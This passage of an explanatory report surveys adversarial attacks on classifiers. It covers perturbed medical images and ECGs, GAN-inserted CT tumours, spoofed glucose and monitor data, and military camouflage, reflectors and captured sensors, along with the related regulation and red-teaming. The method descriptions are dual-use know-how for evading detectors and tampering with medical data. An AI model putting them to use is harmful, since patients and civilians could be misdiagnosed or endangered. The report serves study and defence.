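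The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027, when makers will have to assess each product's security risks, design the product to limit them, and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. The Act lists smart-home assistants, security cameras and smart locks as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale.

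Neither law sets a maximum error rate or treats an accidental error, such as hearing "a city" as "Hey Siri", as a security flaw in itself. Deliberately caused errors are less clear under the EU Act, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That could include a camera model that a known pattern reliably defeats. The Act's introductory text mentions adversarial attacks in connection with products that also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but most doorbells and speakers do not. If burglars began wearing such a pattern, the camera's maker would have to decide whether the 24-hour reporting duty applied.

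## Attacks on classifiers in hospitals and on patients

In most medical experiments, the attacker alters the file after the sensor has made an accurate picture or recording, whereas most attacks in the home change an object or a sound before the sensor records it. The medical attacks therefore depend heavily on who can change medical data, which could be a doctor, a patient, a hospital employee or an intruder on the network.

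### Eye, chest and skin images

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on three classifiers that the team modelled on leading medical systems and built by retraining ResNet-50 on public medical images. One was trained to detect diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles.

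One set of attacks used projected gradient descent to make changes too faint for people to see. Another pasted an adversarial patch onto each picture. The black-box versions were designed on a separately trained model of the same type as the target. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
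| Faint changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. It shows that covering part of the picture does far less damage than a patch designed to mislead the model.

The black-box attacker knew the target's design, which was a big advantage. In the transfer tests described earlier, attacks built on ResNet-50 were much less effective against a vision transformer. Finlayson and colleagues reply that most successful medical classifiers use one of a few common designs, so an attacker could often guess the right one.

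They also suggest that an eye doctor could stick a patch on the camera's lens, but they tested patches only by pasting them into digital images. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, this method greatly overestimated the success of patches at close range and steep angles. The error might be smaller in a clinic, where staff photograph every patient from nearly the same position.

Because the changes are invisible, a doctor who examined the altered picture would probably still make the right diagnosis. The attack is therefore most dangerous where nobody checks the classifier's answer. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first image classifier that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. It looks for diabetic eye disease.

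### Smoothed changes to heart recordings

An attack designed for photographs leaves obvious marks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Projected gradient descent, one such attack, pushes neighbouring samples up or down by fixed steps, which gives the curve square corners that real heartbeats don't have. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* by smoothing the change. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2020.

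If x is the original recording and d is the attacker's raw change, the altered recording is:

x′ = x + [K1(d) + K2(d) + K3(d) + K4(d) + K5(d)] / 5

Each K replaces every value in d with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours, over windows of 5 to 19 samples. A plain average over three samples, for example, would turn a sudden jump of 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 into a gentler 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. The attacker searches for the d that most increases the loss after smoothing, so the smoothing does not undo the attack.

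The attack targeted a 13-layer neural network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying ECGs from a single pair of electrodes, the kind of recording a smartwatch makes. The network classified 88% of the unaltered test recordings correctly. The attack changed the result for 74% of the correctly classified recordings, in some cases from atrial fibrillation to normal, an error that could leave a patient at risk of a stroke untreated.

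Two medical specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that, on average, 98.6% of the pairs showed the same type of rhythm. In another test, they tried to tell altered recordings from originals, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They succeeded 95% of the time with the square-cornered attack but only 62% with the smoothed one.

The researchers made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding random noise to the change and smoothing it again. All of them fooled the network, so the attack did not depend on one exact curve. But the researchers had full knowledge of the network, and they edited stored recordings rather than trying to produce the change through electrodes on a moving person.

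The result may not apply to every wearable device. Cinotti's heart monitor gives its model only the times between heartbeats, so a faint change to the curve would have no effect unless it shifted a detected beat. Han and colleagues suggest that classifiers would be harder to fool if they relied more on such coarse features.

### Tumours added to scans and removed from them

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, altered CT scans so that doctors and software made the same mistake. A CT scan combines many X-ray slices into a three-dimensional picture. Their program cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks the centre, fills the gap with either a tumour or healthy-looking tissue, and pastes the cube back.

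A generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, fills the gap. One network makes fake images, and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to that contest, not to an attack.) The team used a free collection of 888 scans to train two versions, one to add tumours and one to remove them. Each version took 26 hours to train.

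Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The researchers also gave the scans to a classifier that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

| Who diagnosed the scans | Found cancer after the team added tumours | Missed cancer after the team removed tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 patients | 28 of 30 patients |
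| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Classifier | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

On the 20 unaltered scans, the only wrong diagnosis was one cancer that the least experienced radiologist missed. The paper states that the attack fooled the classifier completely, but its results show that the classifier still found cancer in four patients whose tumours the team had tried to remove from the scans.

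The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added tumours still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time, and the removals 87% or 90% (the paper gives both sets of figures). The team also tried a cruder method, pasting in tumours copied from other scans, but it failed. One radiologist identified all ten of these fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

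To find out whether an intruder could reach such scans, the researchers tested a hospital's radiology department with its permission. They got in at night when cleaners opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small hidden computer between the CT scanner and the network. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the hospital sent without effective encryption. They did not alter any patient's scan at the hospital, and the scans that deceived the radiologists came from a research collection.

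Adding a fake tumour to a CT scan is data tampering, because the scanner measured the patient correctly and the image was altered afterwards. The attack on mole photographs also alters a stored image, but it exploits a weakness in one model, and a person still sees the original mole. The altered CT scan shows a convincing tumour, so a classifier that reports cancer is classifying the image correctly. A more robust classifier would also report cancer, as would a second doctor who looked at the same file. A new scan or a biopsy could reveal the deception, because either would examine the patient again.

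### Wearables, glucose monitors and bedside monitors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that attackers who know a medical model completely can still fool it. The evidence that attacks work on unfamiliar models is weaker, and the studies used stored or simulated data instead of devices on patients.

**Heart recordings.** Han and colleagues calculated a new change for each recording. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) looked for a single change that would work on every patient. Heartbeats vary so much between people that a faint change was not enough, so Jia and Liao allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts, 10 to 20 times the limit in earlier attacks.

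The change altered the answer on 82% of recordings with the model it was designed for. On the same data, it worked on 58% of recordings with a second type of network and 31% with a third. It worked on 29% and 35% of recordings in two other collections. An attacker who knew neither the model nor the source of its training data would therefore usually fail.

In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the classifier reported a heart attack, because the change imitated a real warning sign in the curve. A cardiologist might make the same mistake, which would make this attack more like the altered CT scans than like Han's faint changes. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but not how often the altered recordings deceived them.

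After adversarial training on ordinary faint attacks, a model resisted the new attack 90.2% of the time. A model trained only on the new attack resisted faint attacks just 3% of the time, so a defence trained on the latest attack may fail against an older one. Training on both kinds gave good protection, but accuracy on unaltered recordings was only 71.2%.

**Glucose monitors.** Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that sends a glucose reading to a phone every few minutes. Software can use these readings to forecast the wearer's glucose level and recommend a dose of insulin. In *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues simulated an attacker who breaks into the Bluetooth connection and raises the readings, so that the software recommends a dangerously large dose.

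The study used data from 12 patients and a published forecasting model, because makers keep their own models secret. The attack's success varied by patient. Among six of them, it turned between 67.4% and 100% of normal forecasts into high ones when they were fasting, and between 44.2% and 97.9% after meals.

These figures are weak evidence of how easily small changes fool the model, because the attacker could replace a normal reading with a high one, up to 499 milligrams per decilitre. A good model that receives high readings should usually forecast high glucose, so this attack too is mainly data tampering. In the system the researchers describe, the patient has to approve each dose, and a finger-prick test could expose the false readings.

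The study also scores how dangerous each wrong forecast is:

risk = S × (forecast without the attack − forecast under attack)²

S is 32 if the attack turns a normal forecast into a high one, and 64 if it turns a low forecast into a high one, because insulin could kill someone whose glucose is already low. An attack that raises a forecast from 90 to 210 scores 32 × 120² = 460,800. The same rise from a dangerously low 60 scores twice as much. The researchers chose the values of S without help from medical specialists, so the scores are only a rough guide.

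A follow-up, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to models that predict sepsis and death in intensive care. The researchers used the risk scores to pick the patients whose data was hardest to attack, and trained detectors of false readings on those patients. On average, this increased the share of attacks detected by 16.2% for black-box attacks but only 3.9% for white-box ones. The simulated attacker did not know about the detector, so an attack adapted to evade it might do better.

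An attacker could hide a real alarm on a bedside monitor or, as *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes, cause so many false ones that staff stop trusting the monitor. Hospitals already have so many false alarms that staff might not notice a few more.

Some monitors reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, such as an ECG and a light sensor on the finger that detects the pulse. An attacker can then silence an alarm by making one of the two look normal. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) tested this with replay attacks, which substitute an earlier recording for the live signal and are hard to detect because the recording is genuine. Replaying only the finger signal removed 38% of the heart-rate alarms in records of real emergencies. Consistent replay of both signals removed 48%, and none of the detectors tested flagged it.

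**Medical images.** Vision-language models, a newer type of system, answer written questions about images. According to *SafeMed-R1* (2025), projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of medical vision-language models to about 25% if they had been trained without adversarial examples, while adversarially trained ones remained much more accurate. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports attacks on medical images that transfer to commercial models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to alter X-rays in ways that resemble natural variation between patients instead of faint noise. The weakness that Finlayson and colleagues found in 2018 therefore also exists in more recent types of model.

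### How an attacker could reach the data

In August 2018, Douglas McKee of the security company McAfee showed how to falsify a patient's vital signs. Many hospitals connect their bedside monitors to a central station, where nurses watch several patients at once. The monitor McKee studied sent its readings without encryption, and the station did not check who had sent them. From a computer on the same network, he replaced the readings so that the station showed a heart rate falling from 80 to 0 in under five seconds.

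McKee did this on test equipment, not on a ward. The bedside monitor still showed the correct rate, so a nurse who checked on the patient would have seen the difference. A false normal reading would be more dangerous because it would give the nurse no reason to check. The attack did not need to fool a classifier, but any classifier using data from the network would have received the same false readings.

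On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. CISA had found that the monitor could send patients' data to a fixed internet address and accept new software files from it. Someone who controlled that address might be able to take over the monitor and make it show the wrong vital signs.

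CISA called this a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the device, not hidden behaviour in a model. The security company Claroty disagreed and concluded that the cause was probably poor design, because Contec had told hospitals in its manual to use the same address for their own central station. The FDA advised hospitals to disconnect the monitors from the network, or to stop using them if that was not possible. It knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the flaws.

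Attackers can also exploit security features to cause harm. Oesch and colleagues point out that some chips erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. If a heart monitor used such a chip, an attacker who triggered the tamper detection might be able to shut the monitor down at a critical moment.

All of these are routes that an attacker could take. The CT scan experiment, McKee's demonstration and the Contec warning do not show that anyone has used such a route on a real patient's data and caused a device or a doctor to make an error. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (2025) lists altered and replayed data among the attacks reported against wearable heart monitors, but does not describe any particular incident.

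Criminals break into hospital networks, usually to steal records or demand a ransom. In 2014, hackers stole personal data on 4.5 million patients from Community Health Systems, an American hospital company. Such breaches make these routes of attack more plausible, but an intruder who can copy records cannot always alter them.

### Who would gain from a false result

A route matters more if somebody has a reason to use it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argue that the likeliest attackers are people and companies that medical decisions already pay. Together with the 2018 paper, their argument runs roughly as follows:

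1. **Large sums depend on diagnoses, and some people already cheat.** The 2019 paper puts medical fraud at $250 billion. One Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.
2. **Classifiers will increasingly decide who gets paid.** An insurer might require a melanoma classifier to confirm a diagnosis before it pays for surgery, or a regulator might let software measure whether a drug has shrunk tumours in a trial.
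3. **The people who want a particular answer supply the input.** The dermatologist takes the photograph, and the drug company runs the trial. Neither has to break into a network.
4. **Insurers will learn to stop simpler tricks.** A dishonest doctor could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, but software could compare it with earlier pictures of the patient.
5. **An altered image would be hard to prove false.** Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a doctor who altered only those would have a plausible excuse.

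If all five premises hold, making an invisible change to a photograph could be a sensible way to commit fraud. The motive is money rather than injury; Finlayson says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there are "way more effective ways to kill a person".

In the same article, Matthew Lungren of Stanford University replies, "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly." A doctor can bill for a longer or more expensive procedure than the one performed, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. This reply is strong as long as such claims get through, but it does not refute the argument, whose fourth premise is that simple fraud will stop working as insurers improve their checks. Still, insurers would have to block most of the easier methods before many people bothered with altered images, and neither paper shows that they are close to doing so. In 2019,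 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care.

The easier methods can also exploit software. The 2019 paper describes how the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse payment. It recommended billing instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Such a claim can be entirely true even though the doctor has worded it to change the insurer's decision.

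Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many changes to a classifier's input correct errors instead of causing them. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a painkiller to a patient who needs it, and the doctor rewords the record until the software approves. The insurer might call this an attack, while the doctor would call it good care. If nobody knows the right decision for that patient, the input alone doesn't show whether the change caused an error or corrected one.

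Slee therefore criticises one of the paper's proposed defences, which is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee fears that this would also stop doctors from working around bad decisions. However, a doctor could still choose the camera angle or the wording of a record, so the fingerprint would not stop every workaround or every fraud.

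Slee also argues that the 2019 paper neglects cheating by insurers. The 2018 paper does give an example, in which an insurer makes faint changes to pictures of mildly diseased eyes so that it has to pay for fewer operations.

Mirsky and colleagues give hypothetical examples of other motives for altering scans. Someone could add a spinal fracture to their own scan to claim disability insurance, or add a tumour to a politician's scan to end a campaign. A criminal could also alter a few scans at a hospital and demand payment to reveal which ones. The hospital might pay because it could no longer trust its records, even if the fake tumours were unconvincing.

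### US and EU rules

Since March 2023, US law has required makers who apply to sell a new internet-capable medical device to show how they will find and fix security flaws and to list the device's software components. The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued in June 2025, recommends that makers write a threat model, test the device's security, encrypt its data and verify who sent it. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the FDA in some other way. The law does not cover devices already on the market unless a change to the device requires a new application, so hospitals can keep using older monitors that send unprotected readings.

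Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 addresses AI more directly. It lists poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats that makers of AI-enabled devices should consider, along with accidental problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy. It sets no minimum accuracy under attack. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a maker agree with the FDA in advance on some changes to a model. If those changes include retraining, the maker could respond to a newly discovered attack without a new application.

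In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither the Act nor the FDA sets a minimum score that systems must reach.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

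Article 15 may cover some of these attacks better than others. It requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", which clearly describes an intruder on a hospital network. A dermatologist who alters a patient's photograph is an authorised user, but the duty to guard against adversarial examples might still cover the photograph. When an attacker adds a tumour to a CT scan, the classifier reads the altered scan correctly, and the weakness lies in the hospital's network. The classifier's maker could meet its duties under Article 15 and still have no way to detect the change.

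## Attacks on military classifiers

Most known attempts to deceive military classifiers alter the object rather than the sensor or its data, because an army can change how its own equipment looks. The two best-documented cases come from Russia's war in Ukraine. Photographs show what the Russians did, but neither side has published measurements of how it affected Ukraine's weapons.

### Tyres on bombers

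Satellite photographs from August 2023 show car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including Su-34 combat jets.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missile seekers than to shield the aircraft from small drones, which some observers thought possible. These seekers compare a camera's view with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which use an infrared camera to find the target at the end of their flight. Jamming does not affect such a seeker, so changing the target's appearance is one of the few ways to defeat it.

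In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres on Russian bombers as an example in a public talk on AI. If somebody puts tyres on a plane's wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as confirmation of why Russia used them, but she said only that tyres confuse many models. She gave no failure rate and did not say that the tyres had ever saved a bomber. Some missile seekers match images using rules that engineers wrote, not machine learning, so the tyres may not have been tested against a machine-learning classifier.

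Moore was more concerned with how quickly an army can respond. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and retrain a model, because an answer that takes six months is useless if the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. Suppose retraining takes R days and the enemy changes the disguise every T days. If R is smaller than T, then:

share of time that the disguise is new to the model = R / T

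If the disguise changes every month and retraining takes a week, the model is untrained on the current disguise about 23% of the time. If retraining takes six months, the model is always untrained on the current disguise.

Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to make classifiers mistake them for real aircraft. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an enemy's algorithms would soon discount an inflatable F-35 unless it also imitated the real aircraft's signature and the activity around it.

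### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with high-contrast paint began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, zebra-like stripes and leafy swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels. They resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

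The striped Russian trucks carry supplies along roads that Ukraine was attacking with medium-range drones. Russian military bloggers, not officials, said the paint was meant to confuse the drones' guidance. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reprints a France 24 investigation, reports that one blogger named the intended target as the American-made Hornet, a drone that uses AI in the last part of its flight. Outside experts found this purpose plausible, and it is hard to think of another reason to make a truck so conspicuous.

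Todd Humphreys, who studies navigation and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint is a deliberate way of pushing the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy adds that Russian vehicles tend to share the same colours and markings, so a model may have learned to rely on those as well as on the truck's shape.

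Researchers optimised the stop-sign stickers against a particular model, but a soldier can paint white stripes on a truck without gradients, queries or a captured drone. However, nobody can predict how far an untested pattern will lower the score. In the invented drone example, stripes that lowered the score of the truck on the open road from 0.96 to 0.70 would achieve nothing at a threshold of 0.60, because the score would still be above it.

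Humphreys also expects any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. Developers can retrain faster by generating the training images on a computer, and a model trained on many patterns might learn to ignore paint altogether. Newdick says it is unclear how hard that would be if the patterns keep changing.

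Newdick suggests that drones could even be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a model trained too heavily on stripes might also react to a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building. Paint meant to cause false rejects could then lead to false accepts that kill civilians.

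On June 3, 2026, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, denied that the paint works. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no hit rates, and a commander has good reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms. His view is a little more persuasive because he was doubting his own side's countermeasure, but he had no data either.

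A useful test would compare how often the same drones detect painted and unpainted trucks at similar distances and in similar light. Ukraine's drone units probably have enough video to do this, but they would gain nothing by publishing the result.

### Thermal cameras and human operators

Kolesnyk could be right even if the paint fools the classifier, because the drone may have another sensor or a person watching its video. Marijan points out that a thermal camera detects heat from the vehicle's engine and body, which stripes do not change. Newdick expects paint to matter least at longer infrared wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, says much also depends on how a drone combines data from its two cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat a vehicle gives off.

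Human operators can also limit the effect of these attacks. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe that a human always authorises a strike. The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) also described battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators.

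People notice a striped truck more easily than a green one, so the paint helps only where software does most of the searching. Newdick thinks it is intended for that situation. One operator can supervise several Hornets, and the paint's value depends on how much attention the operator gives each drone's video.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier detects 80% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones, while a person who watches the video throughout notices 50% of green trucks and 80% of striped ones. If the person and the classifier make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them finds the truck is:

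chance = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − w × h)

Here c is the classifier's detection rate, h is the person's, and w is the share of time the person spends watching that drone's video.

| Operator's attention | Green truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, watched all the time | 90% | 88% |
| Five drones, watched in turn | 82% | 50% |
| Nobody watching | 80% | 40% |

In this example, the paint gives trucks almost no protection from a drone with its own operator, but it saves many trucks when drones share an operator. To avoid jamming, both armies use drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable. Against these, the paint would probably do more harm than good.

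The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian drone that reportedly classifies and selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests in May 2025. If the drone's classifier were deceived, no one would be there to overrule it the way Petrov overruled the Soviet warning system in 1983.

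Even a visible miss can be hard to explain without the drone's internal data. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. The institute attributes the miss to a fault in the drone's tracking. If the vehicle had been painted with stripes, observers might have thought the paint caused the miss.

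### Eight Marines and a robot

People can also move in ways that fall outside a classifier's training data. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a story from Phil Root, an official at the research agency DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people, using a squad of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it undetected.

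All eight Marines evaded the detection system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they moved, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking Marines, so it missed all of them, although any human guard would have noticed them.

Eight attempts are a small sample, but a system that detected 31% of such attempts would miss eight in a row only about 5% of the time, if the attempts were independent. However, the published account is an anecdote that omits the system's settings and its false-accept rate. The detector it describes also had only a week of training, and one trained on more varied examples might well do better.

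The Marines knew what the system had been trained on because they had watched the training, an advantage that an enemy would lack at first. An army that captured a detector could gain the same advantage by testing disguises on it.

### Patches seen from the air

Two studies tested whether optimised patterns could hide large objects from a detector in images taken from above. In 2020, Ajaya Adhikari and colleagues, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, designed adversarial patches for aircraft in aerial photographs. The patches could stop the detector from reporting an aircraft while covering only a small part of it, whereas a camouflage net has to cover the whole aircraft. The team varied the patches' size, number, position and conspicuousness, and concluded that they were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. That conclusion went beyond the evidence, because the team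 added the patches only to digital images, not to real aircraft.

In a study published in 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues printed adversarial patches, put them on or around real cars, and photographed the cars from above. Designers of such patches usually optimise them over many views and penalise unprintable colours, as with the stop-sign stickers, but also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring points, which a distant camera would blur. The patches substantially weakened the detector. Because one version lies on the ground around the car, an attacker may not have to touch the vehicle, though this version suits parked cars better than moving ones.

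Du and colleagues were interested in satellites, for which weather, season and distance all make the attack harder. Distance limits how much of the pattern the camera records. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, as it might for a low drone, a patch 2 metres square fills 10,000 pixels. In an image from one of the sharpest commercial satellites, where a pixel covers about 30 centimetres, the same patch fills about 44 pixels. The attacker then has far fewer pixel values to change, and the image loses any detail finer than 30 centimetres.

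Both experiments show that the method can work from above. Neither involved a military detector, an enemy who changed the model, or trucks covered in mud, so they do not establish whether a patch would hide a particular truck from a Hornet.

### Reflectors that deceive radar

Paint has almost no effect on radar. A synthetic aperture radar, carried by an aircraft or satellite, sends out radio pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through cloud. Metal corners and edges send back strong echoes and appear as bright spots, which a classifier can use to tell a tank from a truck.

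Early attacks changed the pixels of such pictures directly, which an enemy on the ground has no way of doing. In 2022, Bowen Peng and colleagues instead restricted the attack to changes that reflecting objects could cause:

altered picture = original picture + E(p1) + E(p2) + … + E(pk)

Each E is the calculated echo of one extra reflector, and each p describes that reflector's position, shape and strength. The attacker uses gradients to search for the values of p that most mislead the classifier. Tests used MSTAR, a public collection of American radar images of military vehicles. The false echoes survived later image processing better than ordinary pixel changes did.

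Some of the positions found by such a search are useless because they lie in the vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse would reach a reflector. Tian Ye and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by allowing reflectors only on the vehicle. Under that rule, their attack succeeded much more often than the existing method. Soldiers could in principle bolt metal reflectors to a tank at the positions the attack finds.

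Both teams edited stored pictures rather than fitting reflectors to a vehicle. A real reflector's echo changes with the radar's angle, so a different flight path might spoil the effect, as might a reflector a few centimetres out of place. Deceiving radar also does not change how the vehicle looks, and hiding a tank from every sensor would require paint, heat shielding and reflectors that did not interfere with one another.

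### Networks of sensors on ground the enemy holds

Armies increasingly link cameras, microphones, vibration sensors, drones and vehicles so that several devices can confirm one target. The US Army Research Laboratory calls such a network the Internet of Battlefield Things, and in 2017 it committed $25 million to the first five years of a university research alliance on the subject. The alliance studied networks that mix military devices with less trustworthy civilian ones and must keep working while an enemy interferes.

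Combining sensors makes some deceptions harder. A microphone can still pick up the engine of a truck disguised with stripes, and a ground-vibration sensor can still detect the footsteps of a person hidden under a cardboard box. But unlike a home camera, a sensor that an army leaves beside a road may end up in territory the enemy controls. The enemy can then dig up the sensor, copy its model and the secret codes that identify it to the network, and put it back under enemy control.

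Suppose nine sensors watch a road. Each detects a passing truck 80% of the time, and the hub reports a truck when at least five sensors detect one. The enemy has captured some of the sensors and made them always report an empty road.

| Captured sensors | Chance that the hub reports a truck |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 85.2% |
| 3 | 65.5% |
| 4 | 32.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

The network tolerates one captured sensor well, but with three captured it performs worse than a single uncaptured sensor. Requiring only three sensors to agree would restore detection to 98.3% even with three captured, but those three could then report a convoy that did not exist without any help from the others. The army would have to decide whether a missed truck or a false alarm is worse. The figures also assume that uncaptured sensors fail independently, but heavy rain or a jammer could stop them all from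 reporting at once.

Anyone who controls the ground can also stage scenes for the remaining sensors. If an army retrains its models on the sensors' recordings, the enemy could corrupt the training data without breaking into any system, by driving oddly painted trucks past the sensors for weeks. Recordings from behind enemy lines would also be difficult to label, because nobody could check in person what had passed.

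The Russian drone that flies without an operator reportedly carries an Nvidia Jetson module. Researchers have extracted a model's weights from the emissions of a small computer in the same family. If Ukraine recovered one of these drones but could not extract its model, it might still be able to show the camera test pictures and watch how the drone reacted.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA argues that almost nobody has tested attacks under battlefield conditions. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* describes the risk to military systems as largely unknown. The SABER programme is meant to build a red team that can measure this risk on machines the US military might use within one to three years.

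The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks others have concentrated too much on the model. "There are more areas of vulnerability than just the model," he says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He includes the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. The red team can therefore combine several kinds of attack, but hacking that simply switches off the vehicle is outside the programme's scope.

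The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Driverless ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, GPS, laser ranging, radar and a sensor for vegetation | Camera, sometimes a thermal camera |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
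| Defenders' aim | Drive faster across rough ground | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Slow the vehicle down | Make the mission fail |

Bastian chose two different machines, hoping that methods that work on both would also work on new ones. By the end of each exercise, the red team should have raised its effectiveness score by 40% from the first experiment. The score rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

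One weakness of the score is that the red team could meet the target without doing any more damage. Suppose an attack leaves a vehicle with 60% of its normal speed, and its time and cost are 0.5 and 0.4 on their scales. With equal weights, the average of the three values is 0.5, so the score is 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the same attack became quicker and cheaper, so that time and cost added up to 0.47 instead of 0.9, the score would reach the 2.8 that DARPA wants. It would still be useful to know that the attack had become cheaper, because an enemy can repeat cheap attacks.

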